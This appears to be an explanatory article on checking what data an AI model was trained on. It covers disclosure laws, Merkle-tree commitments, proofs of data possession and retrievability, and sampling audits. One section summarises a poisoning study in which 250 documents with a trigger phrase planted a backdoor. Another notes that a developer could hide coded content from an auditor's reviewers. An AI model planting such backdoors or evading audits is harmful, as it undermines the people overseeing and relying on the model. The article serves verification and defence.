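# Using proofs of retrievability and sampling audits to verify what data an AI model was trained on

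## What claims about training data might an outsider want to check?

In training data verification, an outside party (the auditor) checks what the company that trained an AI model (the developer) says about the model's training data. Developers make such claims in marketing, in court and, since 2025, in documents required by law, but most outsiders have no way to check them.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict text. The weights start out random. The developer splits the training text into tokens (words or pieces of words), groups them into batches and runs each batch through the model in turn. After each batch, the training program measures the error in the model's predictions and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This completes one training step, and a large run takes hundreds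 of thousands of steps or more. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not lose the whole run. Most developers train in stages, starting with a huge general collection of text and then using smaller, more carefully chosen sets.

A trained model's weights contain no list of the documents it was trained on. The usual public record is a model card, a short description that the developer writes about its own model. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that readers have to take model cards at face value, since nothing stops a publisher from lying in one, and that the cards are often vague about training data in particular.

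### Four kinds of claim

An inclusion claim is the claim that the developer trained on certain data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, was trained on one of the illustrator's drawings. Rights holders usually need to know this before they can argue about whether the use was lawful or what it should have cost. In one such dispute, reported in Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, 13 bestselling authors sued Meta for training on their books without consent and want to appeal a ruling that the training was fair. Developers may also want to prove inclusion. For example, a developer that pays publishers for each article it trains on would want to show them that its count is honest.

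An exclusion claim is a claim that the developer did not train on certain data. Regulators might care most about this kind of claim. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing some types of training data is probably the best safeguard against people using models to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency nobody outside can tell whether a developer has removed them. Ordinary transparency would not settle the question, because a developer can write "we filtered out dangerous biology papers" even if the filter failed or never ran.

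Exclusivity is the stronger claim that the developer trained on the declared dataset and nothing else. A company might buy a model because the seller advertises it as trained only on licensed and public-domain text. A single undeclared folder of pirated books would make the advertisement false, even if all the declared data were licensed or in the public domain. The company might also worry about sabotage, since an attacker who adds poisoned documents to the training data can bias the resulting model.

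Composition claims concern proportions or totals, such as the share of licensed text or the number of tokens. If two governments agreed to cap the number of tokens used to train any one model, as a rough limit on how capable models become, each would want to check the other's count. A firm building a product for Portuguese speakers would want to know how much Portuguese the model's training data contains.

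Some of these claims are harder to prove than others. To prove inclusion, the developer has to produce the document and show that training used it, and the rest of the data hardly matters. Exclusion concerns everything the model was trained on. If an auditor could be sure that the declared dataset was complete, they could check exclusion by searching it and composition by counting what it contains. Without that assurance, a developer could hand over a dataset that passes both checks and still have trained on other data. Exclusion and composition therefore both depend on exclusivity, and to verify that, an auditor has to rule out data nobody has shown them.

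### What developers must disclose today

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover all stages of training, name the main datasets, and describe the crawlers that collected text from the web. The summary must also list the top 10 percent of internet domains by volume of content supplied, though this rule is lighter for small companies.

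Providers give only limited information about licensed data, and they name other private datasets only if the public already knows of them. They report the amount of text, images or other material by picking one of three very broad size ranges. They need not give the exact mix of sources or list individual works. If a rights holder asks about a website missing from the list, the Commission recommends that the provider answer but does not require it.

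Of the four kinds of claim, such a summary contains inclusion claims about whole datasets and large websites, but almost nothing about composition. It also amounts to a loose exclusivity claim, because the Commission wants the account of sources to be comprehensive. If a provider leaves out an embarrassing source, its summary is false even if every line in it is correct.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary available on 12 January 2026 and found five, none of them from a major provider. They then built a grading scheme with 242 measures across six dimensions, including correctness. However, a reader who has only the published summary can judge whether it is clear and complete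 much more easily than whether it is true.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, did not change this date (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On 24 August the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

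None of this obliges a provider to publish evidence that its summary is true. The Commission expects good faith and accuracy, and the AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether specific content went into a model. Under *Recital 108* (European Commission), the Office monitors compliance without assessing the training data work by work for copyright. It can act on complaints and on alerts from its panel of independent scientists (WilmerHale, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*), and it has opened a channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). An insider might therefore expose a false summary. A suspicious official could also demand internal records, but would then have to work out whether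 they describe the training run that actually took place.

California's law asks for something similar. AB 2013, the Generative Artificial Intelligence: Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative systems that developers have made available since January 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary on their websites that addresses 12 categories of information, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) reports. These include:

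- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are sometimes enough;
- whether the data contains personal information or material under copyright;
- when the developer collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the act "modest on its face". It does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so the illustrator gets at most a lead, perhaps the name of a source and a collection period. OpenAI's disclosure sorts the data for all its systems into broad groups such as public material and data from partnerships. None of the 12 topics requires proof. The act sets no penalties of its own, and Popular AI cites a legislative committee's analysis that named California's general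 law against unfair competition as the likely means of enforcement.

xAI sued over California's training data law on 29 December 2025. The company argues that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to the complaint as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty to publish remains in force for now.

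Whatever the courts decide, a company that will go to court over a high-level summary is unlikely to publish the dataset itself, so a usable method of checking has to work on data that stays mostly secret. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists "Verification of Training Data" as an unsolved technical problem. It uses "verification" to mean that developers or third parties can check claims about a system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety, and it directs the problem to readers who know machine-learning theory or cryptography. Cryptography already has a standard way to commit to a fixed set of data without revealing it.

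### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns an input of any size into 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same 32 bytes, and changing one letter gives a completely different result. Many inputs must share a fingerprint, since there are more possible inputs than fingerprints, but nobody can feasibly find two that do.

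A hash can serve as a commitment, a published value that fixes data without revealing it. A developer could hash its dataset on the day training begins and publish the result. If it shows an auditor a dataset two years later, the auditor can hash that dataset and compare the two values. A match means the developer has not altered the data since.

If a developer publishes bare hashes of its documents, outsiders can test for any document they can guess. Anyone who owns a copy of a famous novel, for example, can hash it and look for the result among the published hashes. The usual remedy is to attach a long random number to each document before hashing it. The developer reveals that number only when it chooses to reveal the document.

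A single hash over an entire dataset is clumsy, though, because an auditor who wants to check one document has to obtain everything. A Merkle tree solves this. It is a tree of hashes whose single top value, the root, commits to every item below it. For four documents D1 to D4, with H as the hash function, it looks like this (each document already includes its random number):

```
                root = H(h12, h34)
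               /                  \
       h12 = H(h1, h2)      h34 = H(h3, h4)
         /        \            /        \
   h1 = H(D1)  h2 = H(D2)  h3 = H(D3)  h4 = H(D4)
```

The developer hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, and publishes only that root. Now suppose an auditor asks for proof that D3 is in the dataset. The developer hands over D3 itself, its position, and two hashes, h4 and h12. The auditor then:

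1. hashes D3 to get h3;
2. hashes h3 together with h4 to get h34;
3. hashes h12 together with h34 and compares the result with the published root.

If they match, D3 was in the dataset when the developer published the root. The two hashes the developer supplied are the inclusion proof. The auditor learns nothing useful about D1, D2 or D4 from them.

A cheating developer might try to pass off another document, D3*, as the third one. Its hash would differ from h3, so the developer would need substitutes for h4 or h12 that still lead to the old root. Finding them would require producing two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly do.

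Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers use Merkle trees and related structures to commit to their training data, so that they can later prove whether a particular item is in the committed set. They also recommend that developers register the models they release in public logs that anyone can read and nobody can rewrite, like those that already record websites' security certificates. A developer could record its Merkle root in the same kind of log, so that it cannot quietly show one root to a regulator and a different one to a customer.

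### An example corpus

A real dataset is far larger than four documents, so the example here is an invented corpus of 10 billion English documents. At about 4 kilobytes each, they total 40 terabytes, or about 10 trillion tokens at roughly four characters per token.

Each additional level of a Merkle tree doubles the number of documents it can hold. Thirty-three levels of hashing above the documents' own hashes are enough for about 8.6 billion documents, which is too few, and 34 are enough for about 17.2 billion. The tree for the example corpus therefore has about 34 levels, and an inclusion proof needs one 32-byte hash for each:

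34 × 32 bytes = 1,088 bytes, or about 1.1 kilobytes.

The proof is smaller than the document it concerns. A plain list of all the document hashes, by contrast, would take up 320 gigabytes. Doubling the size of the corpus would add only 32 bytes to the proof.

With a 32-byte root and about a kilobyte per question, an auditor can hold a developer to one fixed version of a 40-terabyte dataset and inspect any document in it that the developer agrees to open. The root does not prove that the developer trained the model on that dataset, or only on that dataset.

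Cryptographers have long studied how a client who stores a large file with a company can check that the company still has it without downloading the whole file. Two families of protocols, provable data possession and proofs of retrievability, let the client do this by querying the server about a few random blocks. The client once held the file and only wants to know whether it survives. But an auditor of training data has typically never seen the dataset, has to rely on the developer to supply it, and wants to know whether and how it was used to produce a set of weights. Despite these differences, can methods for checking stored files, alone or with additions, check claims of inclusion, exclusion, exclusivity and composition?

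## How do storage audits show that a server still holds a file?

A company that stores other people's files may lie about them to hide a disk failure, or because it has deleted rarely opened files to sell the space twice. A customer who no longer has the original has nothing to compare the server's copy with, and downloading a large archive just to check it is slow and expensive. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) and *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski) offered remedies at about the same time. Both depend on an honest client who prepares the file before the server receives it.

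### One hash of the whole file

If a client checks a file by asking the server for its SHA-256 hash every month, the server can compute the hash once, save the 32 bytes and delete the file. Juels and Kaliski therefore start with a keyed hash, whose output depends on a secret key as well as on the data. Before uploading the file, the client picks a random key, computes the keyed hash and keeps both. To run a check, the client reveals the key and asks the server for the keyed hash. The server could not have computed it earlier without the key, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the server has the whole file now.

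Each key works for only one check, because the server can save the answer. A client who wants a daily check for ten years has to prepare about 3,650 hashes in advance, which is tolerable at 32 bytes each. The bigger problem is that the server has to read the entire file for every check. At 1 gigabyte per second, hashing the 40-terabyte example corpus would take about 11 hours.

Spot checks avoid this because the client asks about a few randomly chosen blocks and the server reads only those. But a client who has deleted the file needs a way to recognise a correct block. *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) describes the simplest version, in which the client computes a short keyed hash of each block and stores the hashes on the server with the file. It later downloads a random selection of blocks with their hashes and uses its key to confirm that they match. For 460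 blocks of 4 kilobytes each, the client downloads about 1.8 megabytes per check. Provable data possession (PDP) cuts the download to about 150 bytes.

### Provable data possession

PDP uses RSA, a form of public-key cryptography that works with remainders after division by a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can find two exponents, d and e, such that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e gives back the original number. Without the primes or d, nobody can feasibly compute the d-th power of a number someone else has chosen.

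The journal version of 2011, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, gives the main scheme in full. It works as follows:

1. The client generates its keys. It gives the server N and a base number g, and keeps d, e and a random value v secret.
2. It cuts the file into blocks, treats block i as one enormous number b_i, and computes a tag for it: `T_i = (h(v, i) × g^(b_i))^d mod N`. Here h is a hash function that turns v and the block's position into a number. The client uploads the blocks and the tags, and can then delete both.
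3. To challenge the server, the client sends the number of blocks it wants to check and two short random keys. The server uses one key to work out which blocks to read and the other to work out a random multiplier for each. The client also sends g^s, where s is a new random number that it keeps secret.
4. The server multiplies each chosen block by its multiplier and adds up the results to get a single number, M. It raises g^s to the power M and hashes the result. It also raises each chosen block's tag to the power of the same multiplier and multiplies these together to get one combined tag, T. It sends back T and the hash.
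5. The client raises T to the power e, which cancels d, and divides out the h values, which it can recompute from v and the positions. This leaves g^M. It raises that to the power s, hashes it and compares the result with the server's hash.

The answer stays short because of what happens when the server multiplies tags together. For two blocks with multipliers of 1, and with h1 and h2 standing for the two hash values:

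```
(h1 × g^b1)^d × (h2 × g^b2)^d = (h1 × h2 × g^(b1 + b2))^d
```

The result has the same form as a tag for the sum of the two blocks. It is also no longer than one tag, because all the arithmetic is modulo N. This also holds for 460 blocks or 10,000, so the server can answer for all of them with one number, and the client doesn't need to see the blocks.

The other parts of the scheme prevent particular ways of cheating. Tags include positions because otherwise a server that had lost block 7 could answer with block 8 and its tag. Without the multipliers, the server could save space by keeping only sums of blocks. Suppose two blocks hold the numbers 5 and 7, and the server has kept only their sum, 12. If the client's multipliers are 3 and 2, the correct answer is 3 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 29, which the server cannot work out from 12. The new value of s prevents the server from reusing an old answer.

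Ateniese and colleagues also offer a faster scheme that leaves out the multipliers and proves only that the server has the sum of the chosen blocks. They argue that this is often enough, because to prepare every possible sum for a file of 1,000 blocks, with 101 blocks per challenge, a server would have to store about 10^140 sums. In their tests, this version checked a 64-megabyte file in about 0.4 seconds with sampling and 1.8 seconds without.

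The paper's worked example for the main scheme is a 4-gigabyte file cut into one million blocks. The tags take up another 128 megabytes on the server. The client keeps a few hundred bytes of keys (the paper's figure of about 3 kilobytes looks like a slip for 3 kilobits). A challenge takes 168 bytes and an answer 148 bytes. By challenging the server on 460 random blocks, the client has a better than 99 percent chance of noticing if the server has corrupted 1 percent of the file.

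The 1,024-bit RSA keys in this example are now obsolete. With 2,048-bit keys, the tags would take up 256 megabytes and each answer just under 300 bytes, which is still tiny compared with the file.

In the main scheme, only the client can check an answer, because the check requires the client's secrets. Ateniese and colleagues also describe a variant in which the client publishes e and v so that anyone can audit the server. In this variant, the server sends M itself instead of a hash, which makes the answer slightly longer than one block. The original security proof for the variant contained a mistake, which they corrected in October 2007 by limiting the size of the blocks. The variant also leaks data, because each M is a weighted sum of blocks, and an auditor who collects enough of these sums for the same blocks can solve the resulting equations to recover the blocks.

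Later schemes improved on this. *Privacy-Preserving Audit and Extraction of Digital Contents* (Shah, Swaminathan and Baker, 2008) describes third-party audits designed to address customers' and storage companies' fears of leaks. *Compact Proofs of Retrievability* (Shacham and Waters, 2013) describes a scheme that lets anyone check that a server still holds a file, using very short challenges and answers.

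### Proofs of retrievability

With PDP, the client learns about the blocks it sampled. A proof of retrievability (POR) is a protocol that shows that the client can recover every bit of the file. Juels and Kaliski achieve this mostly through how the client prepares the file.

The client first applies an error-correcting code, which adds redundant data that the client can later use to recalculate damaged parts. In Juels and Kaliski's example, the client splits a 2-gigabyte file into about 134 million blocks of 16 bytes. It groups the blocks into chunks of 223 and uses a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code, to expand each chunk to 255 blocks. It can then repair any chunk with at most 16 wrong blocks, even if it does not know which ones are wrong.

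Next, the client encrypts every block and adds one million sentinels, random-looking values that it can regenerate from its secret key. Since encrypted data also looks random, the server cannot tell a sentinel from a piece of the file. Finally, the client shuffles all the blocks into a secret order and uploads the result. The upload is about 15 percent larger than the original file, and almost all of the increase comes from the error-correcting code.

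Without the shuffle, a server could tell which 255 blocks formed a chunk. It could then corrupt 17 of them, or 272 bytes in all, and destroy part of the file with almost no chance of touching a sentinel that the client would ask about. With the shuffle, it can only do damage at random. Because the secret order comes from the client's key, the client can also compute where each sentinel is instead of storing a list.

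To check the file, the client sends the server the positions of 1,000 sentinels, and the server returns the values stored there. The client compares these values with the sentinels it regenerates from its key. The sentinels contain no information about the file. They reveal damage to it only because a server that cannot locate the sentinels will, if it damages part of the stored data, damage roughly the same share of them.

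If the server has corrupted 0.5 percent of the blocks, a single challenge has at least a 71.3 percent chance of detecting the damage. After 12 challenges, the chance of having missed it is less than one in a million. These figures are conservative because Juels and Kaliski allow for a server that still returns a corrupted block correctly up to three quarters of the time. If the server had deleted 0.5 percent of the blocks instead, a single challenge would detect the loss more than 99 percent of the time.

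A sentinel works only once, because asking for it reveals where it is. One million sentinels are enough for 1,000 challenges, or one a day for almost three years. Juels and Kaliski also describe a version that allows unlimited checks, in which the client attaches a short keyed hash to every few blocks instead of using sentinels. The file then grows by about 16.5 percent, and the server has to send the blocks themselves, whereas it can condense 1,000 sentinels into about 32 bytes.

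### What does a passed challenge prove?

A correct answer does not by itself prove that the server has the file, because a server that could find the sentinels could keep only the ones it expected to need. Juels and Kaliski's definition therefore requires that if a server passes the challenges often enough, the client can recover the file by sending it more queries.

The procedure for recovering the file from the server's answers is called an extractor. In the sentinel scheme, the extractor requests every block. If the server sometimes gives wrong answers, the extractor requests each block many times and takes the majority answer. It then puts the blocks back in order, removes the sentinels, decrypts the rest and uses the error-correcting code to repair any remaining errors. The client can use this extractor to get its file back, whereas in many cryptographic proofs an extractor is only a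 theoretical device.

The definition uses two numbers, how often the server passes and how likely a server is to pass this often after damaging the file beyond repair. In the 2-gigabyte example with 0.5 percent of blocks corrupted, the chance that the file is beyond repair is less than 1 in 200,000, because the average chunk would have 1.3 damaged blocks and the code fails only if a chunk has at least 17. If the server corrupted more blocks, it would be more likely to destroy the file but would also fail more challenges.

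PDP also has an extractor, but Ateniese and colleagues require only that it could obtain the blocks a challenge covered if the server can answer that challenge.

Neither definition guarantees that a server able to return the file will actually return it. The extractor for a POR works on a server whose state does not change between the challenge and the retrieval, as if someone had seized its disks and could restart it from the same snapshot after every question. A real server can change its behaviour. It can easily distinguish an audit of 1,000 blocks from a retrieval of about 154 million, so it might pass every audit and then demand a ransom for the file.

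Juels and Kaliski admit this and argue that any useful definition would need some restriction of this kind. The same limit applies to recent systems. In a note on a PDP system for the Filecoin storage network, luca and irene (2025) say that passing the proofs makes it more likely that a provider will hand over the data but does not guarantee it.

The original security proof also assumes that the server gets each block right or wrong independently of the others, so it doesn't cover a server that answers whole challenges correctly 40 percent of the time and returns wrong answers otherwise. Bowers, Juels and Oprea, in *Proofs of Retrievability*, later built a framework that covers arbitrary misbehavior by the server.

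### When the damage is small

PDP and POR differ most when the server loses very little. Suppose a client encrypts a 4-gigabyte file and stores it as one million blocks with PDP tags, and the server then loses one block. A challenge that covers 460 random blocks has a 0.046 percent chance of including the missing one. If the client issues one such challenge every day for a year, it has about a 15 percent chance of noticing the loss. The loss could still be serious, because changing a single bit can ruin an encrypted file, as Curtmola and colleagues point out.

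If the client had prepared the same file as a POR, its challenges would probably miss the lost block too, but the error-correcting code would restore the block from the rest of its chunk when the client retrieved the file. Only extensive damage can make the file unrecoverable, and the challenges are good at detecting that.

A client can add this protection to PDP by applying an error-correcting code to the file and then tagging the enlarged file. Curtmola and colleagues, and later Ateniese and colleagues in the journal version, worked out how to do this without shuffling the whole file. Shuffling makes ordinary use slow because the server has to jump around the disk to read blocks that used to be consecutive. It also fails to stay secret if the client reads part of the file in its original order, because the server can see which blocks the client requests and work out which ones belong together.

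The solution leaves the original file in order and adds encrypted, shuffled redundant blocks at the end. Each redundant block protects a secretly chosen group of blocks from all over the file. The server's operator can tell which part of the storage holds the redundancy but not which blocks belong to which group.

To harm the client, a server has to destroy data beyond repair and escape detection. Ateniese and colleagues simulated this for a file of 128,000 blocks, with 12 redundant blocks for every 128 and audits of 1,188 blocks. The client can almost certainly repair the file if the server corrupts a few hundred blocks, and the audit almost certainly detects the damage if it corrupts several thousand. The server's chance of success is highest between these amounts, but it stays below one in 10 billion. The redundant blocks increase storage by a little over 9 percent, not counting the tags.

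The client has to add the error correction itself. Storage companies use error-correcting codes to survive disk failures, but a dishonest employee who knows how the code groups the blocks can destroy a whole group. Curtmola and colleagues therefore have the client encode the file, so that the server cannot see how the blocks are grouped.

### Files that change

These schemes were designed for archives that do not change. If a client edits a few blocks of a file that contains sentinels, the server learns that those blocks are not sentinels and can later corrupt them without failing a challenge.

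PDP tags have a different problem, which is that the server can ignore a change and still pass. If the client replaces block 7 and makes a new tag for the same position, the old block and its old tag remain a valid pair. The client could give each new block a number it has never used before, but it would then have to keep a growing list of which numbers are current. Inserting a block near the start also requires a new tag for every later block, because their positions change.

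Dynamic PDP solves these problems by placing the blocks or their tags in a tree of hashes and having the client keep the root. The simplest version uses a Merkle tree. To replace a block, the client:

1. asks the server for the old block and its inclusion proof, and checks them against the root it holds;
2. replaces the old block's hash with the new one and recomputes the hashes on the path to the top, using the same proof;
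3. keeps the result as its new root and sends the new block to the server.

From then on, the old version of the block fails the check because it does not lead to the new root. To allow insertions, each node can also record how many blocks lie below it, so the client can verify a block's position without giving each block a permanent number.

The work needed for an update grows only with the logarithm of the number of blocks, as does the size of any Merkle inclusion proof. For a file of one million blocks, a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Supporting updates therefore makes the server's answers longer. If the client asks about 460 blocks and the server sends a separate proof for each, the proofs total nearly 300 kilobytes, compared with 148 bytes in the original PDP example. The server can reduce this somewhat by sending the upper hashes, which many of the proofs share, only once.

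### Storage proofs in use

The most visible use of PDP today is on Filecoin, a network where independent companies and individuals are paid to store data. It keeps its records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Filecoin's older method, proof of replication, has providers convert each copy into a sealed form, which suits long-term archives but makes the data slow to read. Vaughan (2025) reported in *Filecoin News 109* that the network launched PDP in May 2025 for data that customers need quickly.

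According to Filecoin's *About PDP*, this system uses Merkle trees rather than the RSA tags of 2007, despite its name. The provider builds a tree over each stored file and records the root on the blockchain. Filecoin Onchain Cloud's *Proof of Data Possession (PDP)* explains that each leaf is 32 bytes of data. A program on the blockchain uses drand, a public source of random numbers that no single organisation controls, to pick which leaves to check. The provider sends those leaves with their inclusion proofs, and the program checks them against the recorded root. Since the random numbers are public and nobody knows them in advance, anyone can confirm that the provider did not choose which leaves were checked.

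Filecoin's *Introducing Proof of Data Possession (PDP)* says that a challenge needs only 160 bytes of data, however large the dataset. This cannot be the full size of a Merkle proof for a large file, because a 1-gibibyte file has about 34 million 32-byte leaves, and the proof for one leaf contains 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. Checking the proofs is still cheap, at a listed price of $0.024 per dataset per month on Filecoin Onchain Cloud.

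Filecoin (2026) reported in March 2026 that its new cloud service held 49.41 tebibytes in 478 datasets, somewhat more data than the example corpus. Providers must prove every 24 hours that they still hold the data, and payments stop automatically if the proofs stop. The documented protocol has no error correction of its own, so it would probably miss a very small loss. The service instead keeps two copies with separate providers by default.

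### Who prepares the file?

In the original PDP and POR schemes, the client computes the tags or hides the sentinels while it still has the file, and keeps its secret keys from the server. A server that had those keys could pass every audit without keeping the file. In the sentinel scheme, it could regenerate every sentinel and use them to answer the challenges. In PDP, it could replace each block with zeros, make valid tags for the new blocks and answer the challenges with those.

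Filecoin's Merkle trees involve no secrets, so the provider can safely build them. But the client still has to check that the root belongs to the right file, which it can do by computing the root from its own copy before deleting that copy. If it skips this check, a provider could build a tree over other data and then prove every day that it still has that other data.

Juels and Kaliski write that an outside auditor would need a "receipt" from the client, including the keys for checking, to know that the proof concerns the file the client submitted. They also imagine a lawsuit in which one side has to archive a collection of documents, and the other side's lawyers want to check the archive against a list without reading the documents. A POR could show the lawyers that the storage company still has everything the first side encoded, but not that the first side encoded every relevant document.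 The same limit applies to a developer that assembles its own training dataset.

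## How much can a random spot check detect?

In the PDP example, a client who asked about 460 random blocks had a more than 99 percent chance of detecting that the server had corrupted 1 percent of the file. The same calculation works for any collection of items, so an auditor can apply it to the documents in a training dataset.

Suppose a share p of the items is bad. A randomly chosen item is then good with probability 1 − p, and c items chosen independently are all good with probability (1 − p)^c. The chance of hitting at least one bad item is therefore:

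```
1 − (1 − p)^c
```

For p = 0.01 and c = 460, the chance of missing every bad item is 0.99^460, or about 0.0098, so the chance of hitting at least one is 99.02 percent. The size of the collection does not affect this chance, because each pick has a 1 percent chance of hitting a bad item whether there are ten thousand items or ten billion. Sampling without picking the same item twice does slightly better, because each good item drawn raises the share of bad ones among the rest. Ateniese and colleagues derive the exact chance for that case, which is 99.1 percent for a file of 10,000 blocks. The difference between the two methods quickly becomes negligible for larger files.

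### Rare documents

To have a 99 percent chance of hitting a bad item, an auditor needs a sample of about 4.6 divided by p. For the 10 billion documents of the example corpus, this gives:

| Forbidden documents | Share of the corpus | Sample needed | Text in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 percent | 460 | 1.8 megabytes |
| 10,000 | one in a million | 4.6 million | 18 gigabytes |
| 100 | one in 100 million | 450 million | 1.8 terabytes |
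| 1 | one in 10 billion | 9.9 billion | 39.6 terabytes |

At a minute per document, one person could read the first sample in a working day. The second would take about 77,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work, so software would have to do most of the reading. In the last case, the auditor has to read 99 percent of the corpus because the chance of picking one particular document equals the share of documents picked.

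The number of samples needed also depends on what counts as an item. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library. If a developer added Books3 to the example corpus with each book as one document, an auditor would need to sample about 234,000 documents. At 500 kilobytes each, the books would make up about 0.25 percent of the text, so an auditor who instead picked random positions in the text and read the document at each one would need only about 1,900 picks. This works only if the developer's commitment includes the length of each document.

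### Training data has no error correction

Storage audits are just as bad at finding small amounts of damage, but an error-correcting code can repair it. If an audit of training data misses a few forbidden documents, nothing in the rest of the corpus cancels out their effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that contained a few hundred altered documents. Each altered document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. They found that 100 of these documents were too few but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents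 supplied only 0.00016 percent of the tokens.

The example corpus has almost 40 times as many tokens as the largest dataset in these experiments. If 250 documents were still enough to sabotage a model trained on it, an auditor would have to inspect about 183 million documents to have a 99 percent chance of drawing at least one of the 250. With a sample of 4.6 million, the chance would be only about 11 percent.

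Some kinds of forbidden text are less dangerous in small amounts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a list of keywords to remove biology texts related to biological weapons from a training corpus. In a test, the list caught 98 percent of such texts. A model trained on the filtered corpus scored about 30 percent on questions about the topic, compared with about 40 percent for a model trained on the unfiltered corpus and about 25 percent for guessing. The texts that slipped through evidently did not teach the model much. For text of this kind, a developer could reasonably claim that fewer than one document in a million is forbidden, and an auditor could test that claim with a sample of 4.6 million documents. To test a claim that there are none, the auditor would have to read practically the whole corpus.

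### Recognising a forbidden document

A stored block either matches what the client uploaded or it doesn't, and the client's tags or hashes settle the question. Whether a document is forbidden is a judgement, and reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer recognises a forbidden document with probability r, each pick succeeds with probability r × p, and the formula becomes:

```
1 − (1 − rp)^c
```

*Catching One in Five* (2026) gives an idea of how low r can be. An AI judge checked the conversations of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, and it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault that occurred. If a reviewer of training documents did equally badly (r = 0.2) and 1 percent of the corpus was forbidden, a sample of 460 would expose the problem only 60 percent of the time. The auditor would need about 2,300 documents to get back to 99 percent.

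A larger sample makes up for missed documents only if the misses are random. If a reviewer never recognises instructions written in a certain code, the detection rate r is zero for those documents and no sample is large enough. A developer that knows how the auditor's software works could exploit this. The auditor can estimate r by mixing known forbidden documents into the reviewers' pile, but the estimate holds only for documents that resemble the planted ones.

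Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran into a problem of this sort in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They tested classifiers, programs that sort documents into harmful and harmless, on AI-written texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed documents and false alarms. But when they used it as the second step in filtering real training text, a model trained on the result did slightly better on questions about such weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the test documents, and that harm is hard to define in a written instruction.

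False alarms add a lot of work to the search for rare documents. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used flagged 8.42 percent of the roughly 410 million documents in their main corpus. If it flagged the same share of the example corpus, a sample of 4.6 million would produce about 387,000 flagged documents. If one document in a million were forbidden, only four or five of those flagged would actually be forbidden. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a classifier to recheck flagged documents, and at one setting the two steps together flagged only 0.94 percent of the corpus. At that rate, people would have to read about 43,000 documents from the sample, but the classifier can wrongly clear a forbidden one.

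Copyright is even harder to check, because a document's text often doesn't show who owns it or what they have allowed. Books3 circulated under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse a work, although the books' owners had granted no such right. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3 percent, at least one of the three had no declared licence. An auditor who relied on licence labels would count many unlicensed documents as licensed.

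### Estimating composition

Sampling works much better for composition claims. Suppose an auditor inspects n random documents, finds that a certain share of them is licensed, and uses this as an estimate for the whole corpus. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the estimate is wrong by e or more:

```
chance of an error of e or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2 × n × e²)
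```

To get within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, the auditor sets e to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05. This gives n = ln(40) / 0.0002, or about 18,445 documents. For 99 percent confidence, the number is about 26,492. The size of the corpus again makes no difference, so 74 megabytes of text are enough to check a claim about a 40-terabyte corpus. To halve the margin of error, the auditor needs four times as many documents.

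Researchers already study large text collections in this way. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) examined small samples of 11 Chinese corpora and found that pollution, such as pornographic and gambling spam, made up between 0.5 and 83 percent of their content. Sampling cut the time to audit one terabyte from months to hours. With differences this large, a buyer could learn a lot from even a rough estimate.

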